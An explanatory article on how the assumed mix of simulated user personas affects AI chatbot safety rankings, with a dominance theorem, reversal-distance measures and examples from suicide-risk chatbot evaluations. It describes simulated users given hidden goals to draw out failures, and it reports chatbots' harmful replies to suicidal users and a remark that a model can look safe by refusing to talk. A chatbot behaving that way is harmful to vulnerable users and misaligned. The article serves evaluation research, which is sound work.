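# When do AI model safety rankings survive a change in the assumed mix of users?

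## How does an assumed user mix enter a model safety ranking?

Persona-based safety evaluation compares AI chatbots by having each one talk to the same set of simulated users. Testers write a profile, or persona, for each type of user they care about. A language model plays the persona in conversation with each chatbot, and the testers count how many conversations turn out harmful. They often then average each chatbot's counts into one number and rank the chatbots from safest to least safe.

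An average across personas needs a weight for each one. A persona in a suicidal crisis can count for as much as a persona who wants help with a spreadsheet, or for a thousandth as much. The testers' choice of weights is a guess about who uses the product, and they rarely have figures to base it on, so it helps to know whether the ranking would stay the same under a different guess. Some rankings stay the same under any weights, but in others a fairly modest change puts another model on top.

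### From conversations to harm rates

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the whole procedure on products that people use today. The team, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, studied how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They tested the companion apps Character.AI (with three characters) and Replika, and the general chatbots Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They created twelve types of user by writing six personas, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in two versions each, one with passive thoughts of suicide and one with a plan that includes a means or a time.

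Liao and colleagues then use the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B to simulate the user. It receives the persona as its instructions and writes the user's side of a 20-turn conversation with the chatbot under test. A third model, GPT-5.4, acts as the judge. It reads the transcript and checks every chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as supplying a method or taking the place of the user's human relationships. If it flags any of these behaviours in even one reply, the whole conversation counts as harmful.

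The simulated user is usually tougher than a real user of the same type would be, because the testers tell it what failure they are looking for. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated users a hidden goal of drawing out the failure, and expert reviewers on the project thought that 61 of 86 sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Testers normally give the model under test none of this information. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, the model is given only the character it should play, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to respond.

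Because the simulated user reacts to what it reads, no two models face the same conversation. ImpactBench limits this variation by fixing some of the user's moves in advance. For example, a student choosing between two courses must mention the enrolment deadline at turn three, in whatever words fit. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues repeated conversations and checked whether they covered the planned objectives, the repeats disagreed 6.1 percent of the time with fixed moves and 18.9 percent without them. Liao and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model to play the user, which takes fewer resources than training one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also describes simulators that researchers trained to imitate people, including when they end the chat.

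The judge often gives a plain yes or no. *CompanionSafe* records a 1 for an unsafe dialogue and a 0 for a safe one. The average over all conversations between one model and one persona is the model's harm rate with that persona, so three harmful conversations out of ten give a rate of 30 percent. Some evaluations instead score severity on a scale and use the average score in place of a harm rate. The harm rate depends heavily on the threshold for "harmful". Claude Sonnet 5 drew at least one flag in 46.7 percent of its conversations with Liao and colleagues' personas, but five or more flags in only 10.0 percent.

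Testers keep the personas apart because the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a judge rates from 1 to 7 how likely the advice is to harm the particular user. The scoring guide's example of a 7 is telling someone with no income to take on major debt, advice that might matter less to someone with a salary. Users' personalities can matter too. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) built 32 personas by setting each of five personality traits to high or low, and ran them against seven models. Across all the personas, 6.69 percent of conversations contained a harmful turn, compared with 13.33 percent for the persona with every trait set to high.

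The raw result of an evaluation is a table with a row for each model and a column for each persona. Someone then reduces each row to a single number to rank the models.

### The average and its weights

Suppose there are K personas, numbered from 1 to K. The aggregate harm rate of a model is

$$H_m(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, h_{mk}$$

The evaluation measures $h_{mk}$, the harm rate of model m with persona k. The user mix $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$ lists each persona's share of the assumed user population, so the shares are nonnegative and add up to 1. If some types of user talk to the chatbot far more often than others, each share should be a share of conversations rather than of users. The weighted average $H_m(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k h_{mk}$ is the expected harm rate of model m if its users came in those proportions. The model with the lowest $H_m(w)$ ranks as safest.

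The evaluation supplies the $h_{mk}$, but somebody has to choose the weights w. The most common choice is an unweighted average, which is easy to mistake for not choosing weights at all. It sets every $w_k$ to 1/K, which is right for a population in which all the personas are equally common. Such a population would be unusual for most products.

The same thing happens when testers skip the table and just report the share of all conversations that went wrong. If $n_k$ of a model's N conversations were with persona k, that overall share equals the formula above with $w_k = n_k/N$, so the number of tests run with each persona sets the user mix. Liao and colleagues kept ten conversations for each product, persona and stage, so each of the twelve personas has a weight of one twelfth, and half of the assumed population is actively planning suicide. GPT-5.5 drew five or more flags in 23.3 percent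 of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts and in 10.0 percent with users who had a plan, and its overall figure of 16.7 percent is the midpoint. Grok 4.3's 82.5 percent is likewise the midpoint of 65.0 and 100.0. If only one in ten of these users had a plan, GPT-5.5 would rise to about 22 percent and Grok would fall to 68.5. These two are too far apart for their order to change, but shifts in opposite directions could reverse the order of closer models.

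ImpactBench has a similar built-in assumption. Each scenario has a teenager version and an adult version, and the main scores weight every conversation equally, so half of the assumed users are between 13 and 17. Visitors to the public website can filter the ranking by age, which gives one age group all the weight. Jindal and colleagues spread their conversations evenly over the 32 personalities. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran their 30 profiles equally often in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*.

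Testing every persona in the same number of conversations gives each cell of the table a fair chance of a decent estimate, including the cells for rare users, who would hardly appear in a realistic sample. An evaluator can still weight the personas unequally when averaging the results.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also tried a second set of weights on their ten models, but they weighted topics rather than users. ImpactBench pools 26 smaller benchmarks of very different sizes, one of which supplies 109 of the 349 criteria for avoiding harm. When every conversation counts equally, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second on harm avoidance with 66.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranks fourth with 63.6 percent. When every benchmark counts equally, they swap places, with Sonnet at 59.3 percent and Luna at 58.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra ranks first either way. Both rankings use the same transcripts and verdicts,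 so the swap comes from the weights and not from any change in the models' behavior.

### An invented example with three models

The following example uses invented harm rates to show how the assumed user mix affects a safety ranking. Three models, A, B and C, have each talked to three personas: a general user, a distressed user and a user with delusional beliefs.

| Model (invented) | General users | Distressed users | Users with delusional beliefs | Aggregate, equal shares | Aggregate, shares of 95, 4 and 1 percent |
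|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 40% | 15.7% | 1.59% |
| B | 2% | 8% | 20% | 10.0% | 2.42% |
| C | 3% | 10% | 45% | 19.3% | 3.70% |

If general users, distressed users and users with delusional beliefs each make up a third of the mix, model A's aggregate is (1 + 6 + 40)/3, or 15.7 percent, and model B is clearly the safest of the three models. If the shares are instead 95, 4 and 1 percent, model A's aggregate falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.04 × 6 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.59 percent, and A becomes the safest, while model C ranks last under both mixes.

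Most of the change in ranking comes from users with delusional beliefs. Under equal shares, they account for 13.3 of A's 15.7 points, so A ranks poorly. Under the second mix, they are one user in a hundred and account for 0.40 of A's 1.59 points. That is still a quarter of A's harmful conversations, but no longer enough to keep A out of first place. The difference between 1 and 2 percent for general users has little effect on the equal-shares average but counts for nearly a full point under the second mix.

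Neither ranking is wrong, but someone who reads only "B is safest" can't tell that the result depends on a third of the users having delusional beliefs.

### Why the mix is uncertain

Researchers who use personas often don't say whom the personas represent. *Whose Personae?*, a 2025 review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, covers 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. Only 22 (35 percent) explicitly discussed in the main text how representative their personas were. Twenty-seven studies targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and about half mentioned no sociodemographic attributes in the main text.

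These figures cover research that uses the word "persona", not safety evaluations specifically. Batzner and colleagues searched the major AI and language-technology conferences for the term, and the largest group of papers they found (44 percent) was about personalisation. Some of the papers assign the persona to the model rather than to a user. The search also stopped in April 2025, before the 2026 evaluations described above. Still, readers can't tell whether the personas are representative if a paper never discusses it, and even a paper that does may not state each persona's share. Within that sample, 35 percent therefore probably overestimates how many studies could defend a particular user mix.

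The user mix is hard to estimate partly because outsiders can't read the companies' usage logs. They can measure harm rates, as Liao and colleagues did by collecting all their conversations through public interfaces without the companies' help. Public usage figures mostly describe reach. Liao and colleagues cite more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI by 2024, with a disproportionate number of adolescents, and a finding that 72 percent of US adolescents have used an AI companion. Neither figure gives the share of conversations in which the user has a suicide plan. Surveys and company data can narrow the range, but a persona is much more specific than an age group, and few people would describe themselves to a pollster in such specific terms.

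A model can also have more than one user population. Jindal and colleagues tested the same seven models as a plain chatbot, a financial specialist and a medical specialist, and these roles would probably attract different users. A user mix that is accurate for the plain chatbot may be very inaccurate for the medical specialist, so which model is safer may depend on the product built on it.

A product's user mix can change over time. Liao and colleagues included Grok partly because it had reached 17.8 percent of the US chatbot market by January 2026. As a product grows, its new users may differ from its existing ones, though this is an inference, not a measurement. Harm rates can change too. Liao and colleagues warn that companies update companion apps and their underlying models without public version numbers, so their results are a snapshot of mid-2026.

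### When the order is enough

These problems would prevent a reliable estimate of how many harmful conversations a model will produce. In the invented example, A's aggregate under one mix is about ten times its aggregate under the other. But many decisions require only a ranking. A school that has to license one of three chatbots needs to know which is safest, and it can tolerate a large error in the rates if the error doesn't change the answer. Similarly, a developer choosing between two candidate versions before a release needs to know which is safer, though Jindal and colleagues also count refusals, since a model can look safe by declining to talk. Liao and colleagues hope their results will help regulators and consumer-protection bodies identify high-risk platforms, and a regulator deciding which product to inspect first needs to know which one ranks lowest.

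Both mixes in the example put C first in that regulator's queue. The school's choice between A and B, however, depends on who its pupils are. A regulator with a fixed limit, say harm in no more than 2 percent of conversations, can't decide from the order alone, because A meets the limit under the second mix but far exceeds it under the first.

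## When does a ranking hold under every user mix?

Model C came last under both mixes in the invented example, and would come last under any other, because it has a higher harm rate than A and B with each of the three personas. The order of A and B depends on the mix, because A is safer with general and distressed users and B is much safer with users who have delusional beliefs.

### The dominance theorem

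To compare two models, subtract one row of the table from the other. Write $d_k = h_{Ak} - h_{Bk}$ for A's harm rate minus B's with persona k. The list $(d_1, \dots, d_K)$ is the difference profile of the pair. If both models serve the same user mix w, their aggregate harm rates differ by

$$H_A(w) - H_B(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, d_k$$

A is at least as safe as B under every mix if and only if A's harm rate is no higher than B's for every persona, meaning no $d_k$ is positive.

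To prove this, suppose first that no $d_k$ is positive. Each term of the sum is then a non-negative share times a number that is zero or negative, so the sum can't be positive, whatever the shares are. Now suppose that A is worse with some persona j, so that $d_j > 0$. If all users have that persona, then $w_j = 1$ and every other share is zero. The difference between the aggregates is then $d_j$, which is positive, so A is less safe than B under that mix.

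The theorem covers every mix, so one exception is enough, even if it is a mix with only one type of user. No real product has such a mix. How far a realistic mix would have to move before the order changes depends on the sizes of the differences as well as their signs.

Model A dominates model B if A's rate is no higher than B's for any persona and strictly lower for at least one. The two can then tie only if the mix consists entirely of personas for which their rates are equal. If every persona has some users, A is strictly safer.

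Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved this result in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for the weighted averages that economists use to rank countries on several dimensions. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which is about how often AI search engines mention a brand, applies the first half to AI evaluation. Both papers assume that the things compared share the same weights. If A and B have different user mixes, A can dominate B and still have the higher aggregate rate, as in Simpson's paradox.

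The proof also gives a cheap way to check a ranking. There are infinitely many mixes, but only K of them put all the users in one persona, and those K decide the matter. *DSAEval* (2026), a test of data-science agents, averages scores for reasoning, code and final results, and recomputes its ranking of 13 agents under 66 sets of weights. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 comes first in 60 of them, and MiMo-V2-Pro in the six with the most weight on code. Three sets would have been enough to find out that first place depends on the weights, since MiMo-V2-Pro leads when code counts for everything and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 leads when either of the other scores does. (The full grid is still useful for seeing where the lead changes.)

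Comparing the ranges of possible aggregates is a worse check. Depending on the mix, A's aggregate can be anywhere from 1 to 40 percent and C's from 3 to 45 percent. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet A is below C under every mix, because a mix that raises A to 40 percent raises C to 45. *Measuring GEO Visibility* warns against subtracting such ranges because doing so can apply different weights to each system.

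A ranking based on dominance also holds for an evaluator who can't settle on one mix, because assigning a probability to each candidate mix amounts to using their probability-weighted average, which is itself a mix.

### From pairs to a full ranking

A ranking of several models holds under every mix only if each model is at least as safe as every model below it with every persona. This dominance is transitive, so it is enough to compare each model with the one directly below it. That takes (M − 1) × K comparisons for M models and K personas, or 192 for the seven models and 32 personas of Jindal and colleagues.

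If even one pair of models crosses, only part of the ranking holds under every user mix. The comparisons that still hold form a partial order. In the example, A and B are both safer than C under every mix, but which of the two is safer depends on the mix. C is therefore always the worst model, and either A or B could be the best.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proves that any finite set of models has at least one undominated model. It also warns that near-ties are not transitive. If an evaluator treats gaps under two percentage points as ties, models with rates of 10, 11.5 and 13 percent tie with their neighbours, but the first and last do not tie. So an evaluator can't build a partial order from "about as safe as".

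*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes reporting the undominated models instead of a single ranking. Its method leaves three models when applied to human preferences on code, mathematics and instruction-following. This shortlist can be too long, because a model can be undominated without ranking first under any mix. If the example also included an invented model D with harm rates of 1.9, 7.9 and 39 percent, D would narrowly beat A with deluded users and B with the other two groups, so neither would dominate it. But a blend of one tenth A and nine tenths B would have rates of 1.9, 7.8 and 22 percent, which are no higher than D's for any group. Under any mix, at least one of A and B would therefore be safer than D.

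Sometimes the positions that hold under every user mix are the ones people need to know. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), a coding benchmark, Gemini-3.1-Pro ranks first and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 second in every language tested, while models in the middle change places. If the overall score is an average over languages, the top two stay the same however the languages are weighted.

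### Uneven gaps and crossings

Two models can keep the same order under every user mix even when the gap between them varies a lot from persona to persona. B beats C by 1 point with general users, 2 points with distressed users and 25 points with deluded users, so B is safer under every mix, though the mix greatly affects by how much. The order of A and B depends on the mix, because the differences between them (−1, −2 and +20 points) include both signs.

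Two models' aggregate scores don't show whether their order holds under every user mix. Foster and his co-authors illustrate this with the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that, in its 2004 version, gave equal weight to health, education and income. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead on all three dimensions, by 0.003, 0.011 and 0.005, so its lead holds under any weights. Ireland was ahead on education and income but 0.037 behind on health, and moving 0.05 of weight to health from each of the other two puts Canada in front. Larger leads can also reverse. Iceland led the United States by 0.012, but the United States was ahead on income, so putting enough weight on income reverses their order.

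Uneven results within one model aren't a crossing either, although they can look like one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that share the user's point of view, compares each model's rate of unsafe responses for six types of harm with that model's overall rate. Gemini-3-flash ranges from 28.2 points below its overall rate for physical harm to 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 also has a higher rate for psychological harm than it does overall, but its overall rate is substantially lower than the other models'. A model can do worse than its own average on one type of harm and still be safer than other models on it. Checking for a crossing requires comparing the models' rates for the same harm or persona.

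### Why dominance gets rarer as personas are added

Adding a persona to an evaluation can break dominance between two models that differ, but it can't create dominance when each model is already safer than the other with at least one persona. If A is safer with nine personas and B is safer with one, neither model can dominate the other, however many personas are added.

A simple baseline shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose that with each persona either model is equally likely to be safer, independently of the others, and that there are no ties. A is safer with all K personas with probability $(1/2)^K$, and so is B, so the chance that one of them dominates is

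$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K = 2^{1-K}$$

That is 25 percent for three personas and 6.25 percent for five. Mathematicians call this setup the random k-dimensional partial order. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) defines it by taking k independent random rankings and ordering two items only when all k rankings agree. *The dimension of sparse and co-sparse random graph orders* (2025) credits the model to Winkler.

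A full ranking is much less likely to hold. With M models, every persona after the first has to produce the same order as the first, which happens with probability $(1/M!)^{K-1}$. For three models and three personas, that is 1 in 36, or 2.8 percent. *MatrAIx* (2026) uses the same arithmetic with the roles swapped, and finds a 0.17 percent probability that three models would put four groups of personas in the same order by chance.

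But independence is a pessimistic assumption. A model that is careful or careless with one vulnerable user is probably the same with others. If harm rates correlate like this, the differences between two models' rates tend to have the same sign across users.

The effect is large even for a moderate correlation. Suppose the gap between two models with persona k equals a part common to all personas minus a part specific to k, and all K + 1 parts are independent draws from one distribution. Any two gaps then have a correlation of 0.5. The gaps are all positive exactly when the common part is the largest of the K + 1 draws, and all negative exactly when it is the smallest, so one model dominates with probability 2/(K + 1).

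| Personas | Dominance, independent gaps | Dominance, gaps correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 12 | 0.05% | 15% |
| 30 | about 1 in 540 million | 6.5% |

*The probability that two random points on the $n$-probability simplex are comparable* (2019) derives the same formula, 2/(n + 1), for a different problem in which the comparisons also depend on each other. The last two rows match the 12 personas of Liao and colleagues and the 30 profiles of Weilnhammer and colleagues. With that many user types, hardly any pair would keep the same order under every mix if the gaps were independent, but a fair number would if the gaps were moderately correlated.

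### What country rankings show about correlation

Foster and his co-authors measured how often dominance occurs in real rankings. The 177 countries in the 2004 HDI form 15,576 pairs, and one country dominates the other in 10,875 of them, or 69.8 percent. If the HDI's three dimensions were independent, the expected share would be 25 percent.

They explain the difference with Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. In the terms used here, take two personas and go through all the pairs of models. Tau is the share of pairs that both personas put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. When there are only two personas and no ties, the pairs in the same order are exactly the pairs with dominance, so

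$$\text{share of pairs with dominance} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

A tau of zero gives one half, matching $2^{1-K}$ for K = 2. With more personas, dominance requires every two of them to agree, so the lowest tau in the table sets a ceiling on the share. The table below compares this ceiling with the actual share for five sets of country data.

| Index | Dimensions | If independent | Lowest tau | Ceiling | Actual share |
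|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 25% | 0.55 | 78% | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 50% | −0.05 | 47% | 47.4% |
| Same index, finer breakdown | 6 | 3.1% | −0.15 | 43% | 4.2% |
| Same index, finest breakdown | 10 | 0.2% | −0.24 | 38% | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 0.2% | −0.34 | 33% | 6.5% |

The ceiling is close to the actual figure for the HDI but nearly useless for the longer lists, where two dimensions may agree well enough but ten rarely agree at once. The number of dimensions doesn't fully explain the results, since the two indices with ten dimensions differ from each other by a factor of four. Foster and his co-authors prove that copying a dimension leaves every dominance relation unchanged, so relations are lost when an added dimension disagrees with the others. In a persona test, adding a second lonely teenager much like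 the first should therefore remove few dominance relations, sampling noise aside, while adding a persona who changes the usual order of the models can remove many.

Whether harm rates across personas behave more like the HDI or the Index of Economic Freedom is an empirical question. Evidence from a neighbouring field is fairly encouraging. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations from five families with prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests, covering 18 categories of harm in ten languages. A factor analysis, which looks for a few common causes behind many correlated results, found one dominant factor, more than seven times as strong as the next. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second dataset, the first factor was only 3.3 times as strong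 as the next, barely above the cutoff of 3, and Zhang and colleagues call that result borderline.

Their results by language are less consistent. Grok models failed most often in English (22.0 percent) and least often in Bengali (12.3 percent), while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Because models are weak in different languages, two with similar overall records could swap ranks when the mix of languages changes. Refusing a plainly harmful request is also a different skill from responding to a distressed person over twenty turns, so a common factor in the first may not extend to the second.

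The top of a ranking can change with the weights even when the measures are strongly correlated. Among the ten highest countries in the HDI, only 4 of the 45 pairs show dominance, compared with 69.8 percent of pairs overall, because the leaders are so close that small differences in one dimension can make their order depend on the weights. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six capability benchmarks. The scores overlap so much that the six behave like about two independent measures, yet 38 percent of random weightings change the top model. The leader under equal weights ranks 441st of 4,576 models in mathematics. Persona evaluations usually compare a handful of leading products, so the top-ten figure is probably a better guide to their results than the overall figure, at least for products with similar aggregate rates.

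### Severity weights

So far every harmful conversation has counted the same. Many people would say that one with a suicidal user matters more than one with a user who gets poor advice about a course, and they would disagree about how much more. Let $s_k > 0$ be the severity of a harmful conversation with persona k. The severity-weighted total for model m is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k\, h_{mk}$$

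The severity weights multiply the mix. Dividing each product $w_k s_k$ by the sum of all the products gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so they form another user mix. The divisor is the same for every model, so the division does not change their order. If A dominates B, then A is at least as safe as B under any mix and any severities, so people who disagree about both can still agree on the order.

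When two models cross, severity weights can reverse their order, just as a change in the user mix can. Under the mix of 95, 4 and 1 percent, A's aggregate was 1.59 percent and B's was 2.42. If a harmful conversation with a deluded user counts ten times as much as any other, A's total becomes 5.19 and B's becomes 4.22, which puts B ahead. Raising the share of deluded users from 1 percent to about 9 would have the same effect on the order. C still has the highest total, at 7.75.

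Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) point out a precedent in welfare economics in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, a later version of their work. Amartya Sen asked which comparisons between societies hold when nobody knows how to measure one person's welfare against another's. He modelled the problem by multiplying each person's welfare by a separate scaling factor before adding up the results. These factors play the same role as severity weights.

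Any increasing transformation of a column, not only multiplication, preserves dominance, because dominance depends only on which model has the lower figure in each column. The transformation can even differ between personas. This holds for transformations of the averages in the table, but transforming the scores of single conversations can change which model has the lower average. Suppose that with some persona model A scores 4 out of 7 for severity every time, while B scores 1 half the time and 6 the other half. B has the lower average, 3.5 against 4. If an evaluator decides that a 6 is as bad as a 10, B's average rises to 5.5 and the order in that column reverses. Changing the threshold for a harmful conversation can also reverse the order. Both changes alter the harm rates, so the evaluator has to check for dominance again.

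Giving each persona a single severity also treats all harm to that persona as equally bad. The judge in Liao and colleagues' paper checks for nine behaviours, and supplying a method of suicide is presumably worse than encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot. An evaluator who wants to weight the behaviours separately needs a column for each combination of persona and behaviour, or 108 columns for Liao and colleagues' twelve personas. A model that is no worse than another in any of the 108 columns is at least as safe under every mix and every set of severities, but with that many comparisons, few pairs of similar models are likely to meet this condition.

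## How large a change in the user mix reverses two models?

When two models cross, they tie at some user mixes, and their ranking reverses as the mix passes through one of these ties. An evaluator who has assumed one mix will want to know how far that mix is from the nearest tie. In the invented example, A and B tie when roughly one user in twenty has delusional beliefs. That is about five times the share in the 95/4/1 mix, but the difference involves only 4 percent of all users.

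### Two personas

Suppose there are only two personas, and A is safer with persona 1 ($d_1 < 0$) while B is safer with persona 2 ($d_2 > 0$). If persona 2 has share w, A's aggregate harm rate minus B's is $(1-w)d_1 + w d_2$. This is zero at the reversal point

$$w^* = \frac{|d_1|}{|d_1| + |d_2|}$$

A is safer by 1 point with general users and B by 20 points with deluded users, so B becomes safer overall once more than 1/21 of users, or 4.76 percent, are deluded. The difference between the aggregates is linear in w, so the ranking reverses only once.

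*LivingArena* (2026), a test in which language models question one another, weights two scores, one for asking and one for answering, instead of two personas. When asking has no weight, GPT-5.5 ranks first and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview second. At a weight of 25 percent, GPT-5.5 is still first, but three models have overtaken DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, which is now fifth. The top five then keep the same order up to a weight of 100 percent, so an evaluator who tried only 25, 50 and 75 percent would have seen no change among them.

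*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) derives the equivalent condition for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate. One program may catch more fraud while another raises fewer false alarms, so the better choice depends on how common fraud is and how much each kind of mistake costs. With five legitimate cases for every fraud and equal costs, one more percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if the program catches at least five more percentage points of fraud. If a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, a fifth of a point is enough.

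Severity weights shift the reversal point for personas in the same way. If a harmful conversation with a deluded user counts ten times as much as one with a general user, the reversal point falls from 4.76 percent to 1/201, or about 0.5 percent.

### The boundary with more personas

With K personas, A and B are equally safe under every mix that satisfies $\sum_k w_k d_k = 0$. Because this equation is linear, these mixes form a flat boundary through the space of mixes, with A safer on one side and B on the other. Athanassoglou (2013), in *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons*, uses the same boundary to compare countries on several indicators.

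For three personas, the possible mixes fill a triangle with one persona at each corner, and the boundary is a straight line across it. The difference profile of A against B is −1, −2 and +20, so the line satisfies

$$w_{\text{deluded}} = \frac{1 + w_{\text{distressed}}}{21}$$

The order of A and B reverses at 4.76 percent deluded users if no users are distressed, at 4.95 percent if 4 percent are distressed, and at 9.09 percent if there are no general users. An evaluator who is confident that fewer than 4.76 percent of users are deluded can therefore put A ahead without knowing the shares of the other two groups. Above 9.09 percent, B is ahead whatever those shares are. Between 4.76 and 9.09 percent, the order depends on the split between general and distressed users.

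Each end of the line is the reversal point for a mix of two personas. With more personas and no ties, the boundary has one corner for each pairing of a persona that favours A with one that favours B, and that corner is the pair's reversal point. If seven of twelve personas favour one model and five favour the other, the boundary has 35 corners.

The boundary is flat because the aggregate harm rate is a weighted average, which some other metrics are not. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) studies AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. The failure and the success may come from different groups, so the formula multiplies the groups' shares together and the boundary curves. In one constructed case, a detector is perfect within each of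 three groups and beats its rival under every mix of two groups, but has a lower AUROC (0.667 against 0.708) when all three are equally common. Of 239 comparisons on real data in which one uncertainty score beat another on all four language tasks, 66 reversed under some mix of the tasks. Checking each group separately is therefore enough for average harm rates but not for pooled AUROC.

### Replacing part of the population

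One way to measure the distance from a starting mix to the boundary is what statisticians call epsilon-contamination. A share 1 − ε of the users keeps the starting mix, and the remaining ε is replaced by users of any kind. The worst case for the leading model is that all the replacements have the persona with which it does worst relative to its rival.

Let L be the leader's advantage under the starting mix and M the rival's advantage with that least favourable persona. The models are level when $(1-\varepsilon)L = \varepsilon M$, which gives

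$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{L}{L + M}$$

Under the 95/4/1 mix, A leads by 0.83 points overall, but B leads by 20 points among deluded users. If all newcomers are deluded, the order reverses when they make up 0.83/20.83, or 4.0 percent, of the population. A product with a million users in this mix could reach that point by gaining about 41,500 such newcomers.

Under equal shares, B leads by 5.67 points. B compares least favourably with A on the distressed user, where A leads by only 2 points, so the order reverses when 74 percent (5.67/7.67) of the equal mix is replaced by distressed users. The size of the change needed to reverse the same two models can depend heavily on the starting mix.

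Foster and colleagues proposed this ratio in 2012 to measure how robust a comparison between two countries is, and proved that it equals the largest ε at which no permitted set of weights reverses the order. On the Human Development Index, Iceland leads the United States by 0.012, and replacing up to 27.9 percent of the weight does not reverse their order. Ireland leads the United States by only 0.008, but their order holds for replacements of up to 67.3 percent, because the United States is ahead of Ireland only on income and only by 0.004.

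Among all 177 countries, about 92 percent of pairs keep their order when a quarter of the weight is replaced. Among the top ten, only 20 of the 45 pairs do, and seven reverse when less than 5 percent is replaced. The closest pair, Switzerland and the Netherlands, swaps at 0.6 percent, which is enough to change the top-ten order. These percentages all start from equal weights, and a realistic user mix for an AI model is probably far less even.

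Filling the whole replaced share with the least favourable persona is deliberately pessimistic. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns that a very small shift can usually change the sign of a result if analysts allow arbitrary shifts, and it recommends restricting them. Foster and colleagues' formula still works with a restriction. For example, if at most half of the newcomers can be deluded, B's largest advantage among them falls from 20 points to 9.5, and the share needed to reverse A's lead rises from 4.0 to 8.0 percent. Analysts need evidence about the product's users to judge which restrictions are realistic.

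Athanassoglou instead calculates what proportion of the mixes within a given ε favour each alternative. In one of his examples, two alternatives score 2.5 and 2.625 under equal weights. By the formula above, their order can reverse once 4.8 percent of the weight changes. But even when 10 percent can change, only 9 percent of the possible weightings favour the alternative that started behind. When all weightings are allowed, 46 percent favour it.

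When 10 percent of the users in a 95/4/1 mix are replaced, B is safer than A in 34 percent of the resulting mixes. B is safer in 87 percent of all possible mixes, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because the figure gives a population in which half the users are deluded the same weight as one in which hardly any are.

Sha and Zhao found a similar effect of distance when they randomly reweighted six benchmarks. The top model changed in 12 percent of trials when the weights were close to equal and in 63 percent when they were very uneven.

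### Moving users between personas

Contamination removes users from every persona in proportion to its share. A real change may be more selective, with one group shrinking while another grows and everyone else stays put. Total variation distance covers this case. It is the smallest share of users who would have to change persona to turn one mix into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(w, w^0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_k - w_k^0|$$

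Each user who changes persona can alter the comparison by at most the spread of the difference profile, its highest value minus its lowest. The gap between the aggregates therefore changes by no more than

$$\mathrm{TV}(w, w^0) \times \left(\max_k d_k - \min_k d_k\right)$$

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves this bound for a single model's average error, and the proof carries over to the difference between two models.

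The spread for A and B is 20 − (−2), or 22 points, so reversing A's lead of 0.83 points from the 95/4/1 mix requires moving at least 0.83/22, or 3.8 percent, of users. This minimum is achievable because 4 percent of users in the starting mix are distressed, and 3.8 percent can move from distressed to deluded. From a 97/2/1 mix the bound is 3.68 percent, but only 2 percent of users are distressed. The rest must come from general users, which raises the required change to 3.76 percent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives an exact formula for such cases. It amounts to removing the required share of users, starting with those most favourable to the leader, and reassigning them all to the least favourable persona.

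Most changes of a given size have a smaller effect than the bound allows. Going from 95/4/1 to equal shares moves 61.7 percent of the user mix, which could change the gap by up to 13.6 points. The actual change is 6.5 points, partly because almost half of the moved share goes to distressed users, with whom A is safer than B.

The two distances are close at the 95/4/1 mix (4.0 and 3.8 percent) but far apart at equal shares, where contamination gives 74 percent and total variation only 26. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the rates that explain this. How fast an average can worsen depends on its maximum minus its minimum under total variation, but on its maximum minus the current average under contamination. At equal shares, B leads because of its results with deluded users. Total variation allows those users to be moved directly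 to the distressed group, which removes B's lead quickly. Contamination removes it more slowly because it also takes two general or distressed users out of the mix for every deluded one.

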